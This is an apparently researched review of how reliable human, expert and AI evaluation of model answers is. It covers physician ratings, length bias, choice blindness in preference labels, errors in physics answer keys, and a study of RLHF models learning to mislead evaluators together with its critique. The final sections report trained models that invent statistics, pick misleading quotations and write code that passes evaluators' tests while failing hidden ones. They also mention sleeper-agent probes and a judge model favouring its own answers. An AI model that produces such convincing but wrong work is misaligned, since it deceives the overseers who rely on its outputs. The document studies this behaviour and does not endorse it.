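In a study by Feng and colleagues, even specialists in the right field often differed about which of two answers was better. Two physicians rating the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but the study counted ratings one step apart on a five-point scale as agreement, and two people choosing at random would meet that standard 52% of the time. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the qualities and only 0.09 on ease of verification.

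The three general-purpose models then judged the same text-only comparisons. They mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best but not about how the others ranked. Four systems form six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairwise orderings, and the reported correlations can be converted into counts of these.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with physicians | Orderings shared with physicians, of 30 |
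|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 |

A coin flip would match 15 on average. GPT-5.5 did worse, partly because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness. Combining the judges did not cancel out their errors. Tau is harsh here because it penalises a judge as much for reversing Claude and Gemini on accuracy as for reversing two systems that the physicians clearly separated.

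OpenEvidence ran the survey, took the questions from its own users, and made the product that won. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The study had no comparison group of less specialised doctors, so it does not measure the effect of matching by specialty. General-purpose tools beat specialised ones in an earlier study, which used 12 physicians from one institution, with no known matching. The difference in matching might explain the opposite result, but the earlier study also used other questions and had physicians score each answer separately against fixed criteria.

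Specialists can also pass their knowledge to judges through written instructions. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about AI answers on the news and turned their reasoning into standards. Two other experts then applied the standards to the sources the answers cited. On sources held back for testing, agreement (alpha) was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for whether a state controlled it, both above the team's minimum of 0.67. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65, just below the minimum, on which way a slanted answer leaned.

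An AI judge built to these standards agreed with the experts about which sources were bad, with a kappa of 0.79. Two AI coding agents that had to write their own criteria reached 0.03 and 0.30. Part of this difference arose because the agents had never seen the experts' definition of "bad", which covered commercial content, informal sources, state-controlled outlets and sources writing outside their competence. Goldfarb and colleagues, whose organisation, Forum AI, develops such judges, acknowledge that their experts' consensus is not the same as truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

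### What evaluators rely on when they cannot check

Evaluators who lack the knowledge or time to check an answer judge it by signs of quality that are easier to see. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics rated chatbot answers in three rounds. Two other academics also rated the answers, then analysed the three evaluators' comments. The three evaluators tended to reward length, fluency and the number of references. They favoured extra detail even when nobody had asked for it, and one complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief.

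Some of the questions contained traps. Gemini described the outcomes of a Brussels summit that never took place and cited credible sources on related subjects. When asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly said that no such charter existed but then listed changes UNESCO had made, and no evaluator objected to the speculation. Scoring each quality separately did not help much, because evaluators confused correctness with depth and relevance with consistency. A developer who collects such scores may mistake one general impression, recorded several times, for several measurements.

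Three evaluators are too few to show how common these habits are, and the researchers changed the questions and the forms between rounds. The evaluators weren't specialists in most of the topics, and the study had no expert group for comparison. Oliveira and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer without making it more accurate.

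The specialist physicians also tended to rate longer answers higher. Each of the four systems had a positive margin on accuracy in comparisons where its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5, which finished last, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. This doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may contain more correct information. But the physicians spent a median of 127 seconds reading two answers and rating them on five qualities, which left little time to check. Ratings of source quality depended least on length.

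### Choice blindness and preference data

The people who supply preferences for RLHF usually compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly they hold those preferences, using a method that psychologists developed with photographs of faces. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they had to explain why they preferred the answer shown on the screen. Four times per worker, this was the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen.

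Participants did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out. One participant had preferred an answer explaining that the name "morning star" came from the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment undermines the use of written explanations as a check on quality, since people explained choices they had not made at the same length and in the same time as choices they had made. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because participants made them before the swap, and ordinary data collection does not swap answers. Participants could also notice a swap without reporting it. Some wrote explanations that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. The pairs came from an old public dataset of short answers,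 so many of the choices may not have mattered to anyone. A more direct sign of unreliable labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

To test how unreliable labels affect reward models, Wu trained models on the same dataset after flipping a share of the preferences. With 10% flipped at random, a small model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% flipped, its accuracy was still above 61%. The average difference between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank faster. For the small model, it halved when about 16% of labels were flipped, and for a larger model, when about 33% were.

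Wu warns that a developer watching accuracy would not notice the damage, because accuracy holds steady. A milder explanation is that the reward model still learns the right order but becomes less sure of it. This can happen when one label in ten is flipped at random, because the other nine are still correct. Errors concentrated in close calls are more worrying. Flipping the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% that were clearest left it largely intact. Wu argues that people's preferences are easiest to overwrite on close calls, but the experiment with people did not test this. The evidence comes from AI judges, which more readily accepted a false account of their choice when their preference was weak.

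Crowdworkers supplied all the human data, so the data don't show whether specialists would notice more swaps in their own field. Replacing people with AI judges does not clearly solve the problem either. Nine of 15 models almost always corrected a false statement about their earlier choice when their written reasoning was still available. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, accepted the false statement 52% of the time, compared with 1.5% when it was available.

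### When disagreement is a difference of view

All these studies treat at least some disagreement as a sign that someone is judging badly. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue instead that experts often apply different but reasonable standards, and that averaging away these differences loses information. A researcher and an investor, for example, can disagree about whether an idea is innovative without either having overlooked anything. In their study, nine experts scored AI-generated business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

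Hwang and colleagues found something similar among their freelancers. One evaluator's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims, so both could have read the same report correctly and still ranked it differently.

But differences of view should be fairly stable, and some of these judgments were not. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to score proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, although none moved by more than one point. The published percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny. Repeating judgments still gives a useful baseline. If two experts' scores differ no more than one expert's scores do after three months, there is little reason to think the two experts have different standards.

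Some disagreement also arises because evaluators look at different things. Hwang and colleagues first let people choose which claims to check, while the AI judge chose its own. When both judged the same claims, their agreement rose to 69% on whether citations supported the claims and 75% on whether they were relevant.

Asking experts to write down their standards does not reliably separate their views from their errors. When Lin and colleagues added experts' stated criteria to a model meant to imitate them, the model matched the scores of seven of the nine experts less often than when it had only their professional background. The written standards of Goldfarb and colleagues worked much better, probably because the team revised them until different experts could apply them consistently, and only then collected the labels. Lin and colleagues asked for criteria after the experts had scored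 the proposals, so the stated criteria may have been rationalisations.

Goldfarb and colleagues also allow for what they call "reasonable pluralism". When experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary, though the team plans to record such ambiguity in future instead of forcing a single label. Lin and colleagues would go further by having AI judges represent a range of expert opinion. This suits questions such as whether a business idea is innovative, but not questions such as whether a cited paper exists, where disagreement only means that some evaluators have not checked. An overall preference between two reports mixes both kinds of question, and the vote does not show which kind divided the experts.

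## When experts' answers are no longer a reliable reference

Sandwiching works only while the experts who supply the reference answers are better than the model. Once the model catches up, a disagreement between them no longer shows which side is wrong. Researchers can tell this has happened when experts stop being able to improve the model's answers, or when the model's apparent mistakes turn out to be errors in the experts' reference answers.

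### Doctors editing model answers

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how models reply in conversations about health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to check which criteria each reply met. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.54 for Grok 3, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.32 for GPT-4o, a model from August 2024.

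OpenAI also asked doctors to write replies, some from scratch and some by editing a model's answer. Doctors who wrote from scratch scored lowest. Doctors' edits raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of answers from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.

The doctors may have run out of medical knowledge to add, but other explanations are possible. Doctors do not normally write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledged. GPT-4.1 was also grading its own answers. OpenAI found that its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors' matched each other's, but a grader can match doctors on average and still miss the particular faults that doctors corrected. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as graders on five clinical tasks, and none matched the doctors' level of agreement on all five.

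HealthBench's criteria also came from doctors. A doctor who could not improve a reply was falling short of a standard that other doctors had helped to set, so the profession could still supply a reference after individual doctors could no longer improve the model's replies. The test may not reflect ordinary practice well, though. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) found that most of the conversations were synthetic and that the mix of diseases did not match what doctors see in clinics.

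*InclusionMed* (2026) describes a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length because longer replies can sway automatic graders. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. Ordinary models scored much lower, with GPT-5.4 at 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 and Grok 4.2 at 36.1. OpenAI built the test and sells the winning product, but about a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have lowered the models' scores.

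Scoring rules can also put AI ahead of doctors. A study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues became known for a result in which AI scored 89% and doctors scored 34%. allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring guide awarded points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests, so a model that listed everything would score well. In the study's one direct comparison, on emergency patients, the AI scored 67% at triage and two senior doctors scored 50% to 55%. By admission, when more information was available, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

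Researchers can also look for this sign by testing whether a doctor and a model together do better than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay that draws a general rule from such results. The essay's main evidence is an analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, in which pairing people with AI improved results when people were better on their own and worsened them when the AI was better. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and most of its evidence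 comes from simulations.

Some results do not fit this rule. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, AI drafts about end-of-life care that doctors had revised scored higher than texts by either doctors or the AI alone. On a five-point scale, the revised drafts scored 1.1 points higher than the doctors' own texts for empathy but only 0.3 higher for medical validity. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a large difference in either direction. In a July 2026 Dartmouth study covered by Medical Economics, doctors still had to remove irrelevant or inaccurate details from AI drafts of messages to patients.

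A good overall score can hide failures on the points that matter most. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five deliberately hard cases. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones, and 55 of the 108 critical criteria were not met by any model. Five cases is a very small sample, and the criteria for each came from an ideal answer drafted by a clinician, so some may reflect one clinician's preferences.

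### Mistakes in the answer key

Many medical questions have no single provable answer, whereas in physics people can often work through a disagreement with the answer key until they find the mistake.

Before testing an agent on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students, Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the problems and the official solutions. It found three errors, all of which Huang confirmed:

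- A graph of orbital speeds in a galaxy fell too steeply with distance. No arrangement of matter could produce it, because some of the mass would have to be negative. A contestant who read the graph accurately could get an answer outside the range that the marking scheme accepted.
- Two figures contradicted each other. One showed gas moving away from the Sun, which lowers the frequency of its signal, and the other showed the frequency rising.
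- One official solution contained a wrong formula, although the number beneath it was right.

Huang knew of nobody who had publicly pointed out these errors, although several teams had already used the problems to score models. The agent earned full marks on the corrected problems in all five runs. Its model came out after the competition, so the model's training data may have included the problems.

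Prior exposure is less of a worry with new problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Every problem had an answer, usually a number, that a program could mark and a solver could not easily guess.

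GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. The organisers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected one each time. The only problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other four agents solved it either.

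Each agent attempted the set only once, so another run might give a slightly different score. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems. If a contributor and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them.

The largest check of this kind is by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. They had physicists examine six widely used sets of physics questions and put each apparent failure into one of three classes:

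- In a model error, the question and the reference answer are sound and the model is wrong.
- In a grader error, the model is right but the marking program rejects its answer. One program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.
- In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is at fault. One question asked how long an electron was in flight but gave no distance or speed.

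Another benchmark error is easy to check by hand. The question asked for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The answer key gave −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Scores are averages over four attempts, or five for CritPt before correction.

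| Question set | Questions, before → after | Score, before → after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
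| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

The rises have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the earlier scores were low mostly because the marking programs were crude, so we can learn little about the experts from those rises. Before the physicists repaired any of the 56 CritPt questions they reviewed, the score on those questions was already 82.6%, so differences in marking probably explain most of that rise too. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of the test Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers deleted 86 questions that the model had failed. If it had scored nothing on those questions, deleting them would alone have raised its score from 47.3% to about 82%. How much that rise means therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right that the questions were faulty.

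CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, gives the clearest evidence against relying on an answer key written by experts. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had failed them, found faults in 30, and repaired 29. The marking method stayed the same after the repairs.

On the first four sets in the table, reviewers looked only at answers that the original marking had rejected. Wrong answers that matched a wrong key still counted as correct, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. The reviewers, who were PhD students, also saw an AI's preliminary review and may have deferred to it. Two of them examined 196 of the 250 rejected answers and chose the same class for 140. In 22 of the other 56 cases, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The final count for these sets includes only 12 model errors, so it could easily have been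 different. But it would have to be far higher for model errors to be the main cause of the low scores.

### Why a faulty key cannot rank strong models

Suppose that 6% of the answers in a key are wrong and that a model is right on 98% of the questions. If its errors have nothing to do with the key's, and it never gives the same wrong answer as the key, its measured score is 0.98 × 0.94, or about 92%. More generally,

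measured score = *a*(1 − *k*) + *s*,

where *a* is the share of questions the model gets right, *k* is the share of the key that is wrong, and *s* is the share of questions on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

The model disagrees with this key on about 7.9 questions in 100, and it is right on 5.9 of them, or three-quarters. A weaker model that is right 80% of the time disagrees on 24.8 and is right on only 4.8 of those, about a fifth. Researchers can therefore use a key for years without noticing its errors, because until models become very good, most disagreements come from the models' errors rather than the key's.

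If *s* were zero for every model, the better model would still score higher on average. The order can reverse when some models repeat the answer key's mistakes, as in this example, where the key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 94 sound questions | 92 | 93 |
| Right on the 6 faulty questions | 6 | 2 |
| Same wrong answer as the key | 0 | 4 |
| Truly right | 98 | 95 |
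| Measured score | 92 | 97 |

Model B might match the key's errors because it saw the key in training or because it is prone to the same mistakes as the key's writer. A model that answers every question correctly can score at most 94 here, so B's 97 should make researchers suspicious. But they can only know that limit if they already know how much of the key is wrong.

Small differences between the best models make the problem worse. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 98.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 on quantum field theory and 97.3% for Sonnet 5.5. These scores would match a test of 75 questions, on which the two models would differ by one answer, and a single mistake in the answer key could create or erase that difference.

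Correcting PHYBench changed how the models ranked. Before correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 had 39.5%, and GPT-5.6-Sol was last with 26.5%. After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol led with 90.2%, Gemini had 89.9%, and Fable was last with 87.6%. The corrected ranking is not trustworthy either, because Ansari and colleagues chose which questions to examine by looking at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures. The questions they deleted were therefore ones that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, but the other models may have earned credit on some of them.

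### Independent derivations and machine-checked proofs

The most direct way to replace a doubtful answer key is to have another expert solve each problem without seeing the first answer. If two experts are each wrong on 6% of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.36%. They can then recheck the questions where their answers differ. But experts who learned from the same textbooks or consulted the same AI model may make the same mistakes, in which case a second solution adds much less.

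The review of CritPt came close to this procedure. CritPt's official answers were not public, so specialists derived their own and compared the model's answers with them. However, only one specialist worked on each question. Specialists could also use AI tools, but had to verify the results independently. Anthropic had separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its model Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected set, close to GPT-5.6-Sol's 87.5%. The models and corrections differed, but the similar scores make it less likely that one team's reviewers were too generous.

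When a task calls for a whole research report, researchers can test the scoring guide by applying it to work that experts already accept. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) did this for 33 tasks, using reports or papers supplied by the people who set the tasks. Many of these references earned full marks. One original paper, on the behaviour of glass, earned only 50%, while a report prepared for the same task earned about 92%. Two other references failed a requirement that was supposed to be essential. Such failures could mean that the paper is wrong, that the guide is wrong, or that the guide includes a requirement outside the paper's aims. Researchers can use them to identify which parts of the guide to re-examine before marking a model down.

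In mathematics, a computer can take over much of the expert's role by checking proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Nobody has to be cleverer than the prover for the check to work, so it can verify results that no human expert had reached. Chandra and colleagues list two such results among the open problems that AI agents have solved. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and for which OpenAI released a formal proof in September 2026. The other, which has a Lean proof, is a conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected paths form in a random network.

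Neither problem could have had an answer key beforehand. The proof checker works without one, and it checks the reasoning as well as the result. TheoPhysEval grades only final answers, so a model could earn credit for a correct number reached by a faulty argument. Huang notes that language models often do this in mathematics, so he graded the Olympiad solutions by hand.

Experts still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended question, as in the dispute over one of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026. Similarly, in the Olympiad's galaxy problem, a proof checker could confirm that a calculation followed from the graph, but someone would have to notice that no real galaxy could match it. Experts also have to judge what a proved result means for practice, which proof checkers don't do.

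### Where experts still lead

Few practical decisions have a formal statement to check. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models on problems European executives face, such as a staffing decision that has to go through a German works council. Forty-seven experienced professionals wrote 413 questions from real cases, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should cover. Two experts judged every answer without knowing which model had produced it. A model counted as solving a question if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on qualities such as reasoning and practicality.

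Claude Fable 5 solved the most questions (56.9%), followed by GPT-5.5 (51.3%). For 33 of the questions, the experts also judged a human expert's answer, again without knowing its origin. The human answers solved 92.4% and ranked first 74% of the time.

The experts' 33 answers met 94.9% of the checklist items, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5 on the full set. This gap is probably too large, because the experts had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the evaluators would be looking for. On the five general qualities, which depend less on the checklist, the averages were much closer, at 4.33 for the experts and 4.14 for Fable 5. In HealthBench Professional, where doctors had no known advantage of this kind, they scored 43.7 out of 100. A fairer comparison would have executives answer questions written by other executives.

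The choice of questions also worked against the models, because questions they could already answer well had little chance of being included. Authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, and this took about 30 attempts.

The blind rankings are better evidence of a human lead, because the expert's answer had to rank above six others to come first. But evaluators often ranked the same answers differently, and the correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.34. The experts may still be ahead on this kind of work, but EuroExec does not establish by how much.

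Even in physics, models that do well on set problems have not become independent researchers. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them, although similar agents had succeeded on open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues found from their own experience that agents were poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related one when the first proved too hard, though they acknowledge that other physicists' experiences may differ. Researchers use both skills before there is a calculation to mark, so an answer key cannot measure them, and judging whether a question was worth asking still requires experts.

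## An experiment on whether feedback training misleads evaluators, and its failed replication

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues tested whether training models on human approval makes their wrong answers more convincing. They had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the trained models' outputs, but hardly any more of them were correct.

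Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, for unintended sophistry. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models by telling them to deceive, by fine-tuning them on harmful behaviour, or by using rewards built to be exploited. Wen and colleagues claimed that the effect also emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut most of the text the model needed to answer its questions. When they restored the text and switched to a newer model, training made the model more accurate instead.

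### Two tasks and three training rewards

Both tasks had known answers. One used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that also appeared in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment. Each question was reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

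The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues first taught Llama 2 to answer and argue in the required form, using 531 examples. For APPS, they taught DeepSeek-Coder to write solutions from 2,148 examples. They then trained each model further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to earn a higher reward.

The answer keys and tests supplied true correctness, and people hired for the study supplied the human ratings. The training reward came in three versions:

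- The task-specific reward for QuALITY was a model that predicted how people had rated answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate.
- The general reward for QuALITY was a model trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- The programming reward involved no learned model. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that most of the initial model's attempts could pass.

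The programming reward imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. By this measure, the reward was a good approximation of how a student evaluates programs in a hurry.

### The evaluators

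For QuALITY, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial. They dismissed people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 students and kept 10, dropping some for submitting chatbot-style answers and others for writing careless tests. The screening should have left people who were harder to fool than the average recruit.

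Readers had three minutes to judge an answer and its argument, and could consult the story as they did so. Students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew whether an output came from the initial or the trained model. Correct verdicts paid more, with readers earning $3 for a right one and $1.50 for a wrong one.

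Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only the top two levels counted as approval, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the output.

The researchers used 250 questions for each comparison. On 200 of them, the initial and trained models were either both right or both wrong, with a balanced number of each. On the other 50, only one model was right. The researchers reweighted the verdicts to reflect how common each case was. They calculated false positive rates only from questions that both models got wrong, so that the trained model could not look more misleading just because it failed on different questions. Each false positive rate is therefore based on about 100 questions.

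### What changed after training

| Training reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After task-specific training, readers were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

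The first two columns also show roughly which kinds of mistakes increased. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, half the sum of the two increases would be the additional wrong outputs that people accepted, and half the difference would be the additional right outputs that they rejected. In programming, nearly all of the 14 additional errors per 100 outputs were wrong programs that students accepted. With the task-specific reward, about 11 of the 16 additional errors were wrong answers that readers accepted, and the other 5 were right answers that they rejected or were unsure about. In that case, training seems to have made wrong answers more convincing and right answers less convincing. The false positive rate does not measure the change for right answers.

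Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that a few gullible evaluators had produced the result. That seems unlikely, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The average rise was statistically significant in all three cases, though the programming result, from ten students, was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.049).

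Evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard with the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests for them.

Confidence also moved in the wrong direction. Readers more often said they were 100% sure of wrong answers. Students mostly moved to 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. These figures are only a rough guide, because the payments for programming discouraged students from admitting they were unsure.

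Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. They conclude that their training code worked and that flaws in the reward had taught the models to mislead.

The second conclusion is better supported for programming than for QuALITY. The true-correctness reward for QuALITY depended only on whether the model chose the right answer, not on its argument, so it did not train the model to improve its explanations. Readers found them unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure. The comparison therefore changed both whether the reward reflected the right answer and whether a persuasive argument could increase it. A cleaner test would have used a reward that scored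 both the answer's correctness and the argument.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The initial Llama model also defended wrong answers, but often badly. It might start by arguing for one option and end by supporting the other, or cite evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, its arguments consistently supported one option, and their fallacies were harder to spot.

The trained model was also better at inventing evidence. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong option. The initial model argued in general terms, while the trained one produced long quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues class as fabricated. A reader agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. In other cases the trained model picked real fragments of the story that seemed to support the wrong option,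 which could mislead even readers who looked them up.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote, although the model had never seen them. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet the student approved the trained model's program after catching that the initial model's was wrong.

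The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. Students usually began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines.

### A probe that failed to flag the errors

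Even if people cannot see that an answer is wrong, the model's internal activity might still show it. A probe is a small classifier that reads this activity. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used one on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its prompt. They built the probe from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant is asked whether it is helpful and answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the internal activity for one answer from the activity for the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activity for each new output lay along it.

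On the sleeper agent, this method scored 99.3% on AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained models, replacing the simple direction with a small neural network. They searched for the best settings, but even the best version did little better than guessing. They conclude that researchers should not test detectors for unintended misleading behaviour only on models deliberately made deceptive.

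That advice is sound, but the failure does not show that the models were hiding what they knew. The sleeper agent behaves differently depending on the trigger, which gives a probe a difference to look for. A model that simply gets a problem wrong may have no internal sign of the error. On QuALITY, this explanation became much more likely after Chandna and his colleagues examined the text the model had been given.

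### The re-examination

Chandna and colleagues wanted to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They ran the original QuALITY code with the general reward. Training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial model released with the original code already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the original team had not known.

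The code cut each story to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The longest stories would not fit in Llama 2 either, but its limit was 4,096 tokens, about eight and a half times the limit in the code. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. It could probably judge this fairly well, since it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories. The standard was strict, though, because the shortened story had to settle the answer unambiguously, and a partial clue would not count.

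The reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the story. They could therefore assess whether an argument sounded good but could not check its quotations. The first author told the critics that the human judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the full story either. However, those judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations came from the text.

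Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these limits. This is not quite fair with regard to the reward model, because an appendix lists its inputs and the story is not among them. But the appendix also omits the story from the language model's inputs, although the code did supply part of it. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand, and nothing in the list indicates that the stories were cut.

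The critics then made three changes for a new run. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), which can read much longer texts, and they had the model reason before answering instead of answering first and justifying it afterwards. They also adjusted the reward model's instructions and the training settings. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, and early in that run some responses ended before reaching an answer.)

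The critics looked at programming only briefly. The code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which shortened 30% to 35% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. The critics suggest that the limit on programs rewarded dense code, which would be hard for students to read. They did not retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

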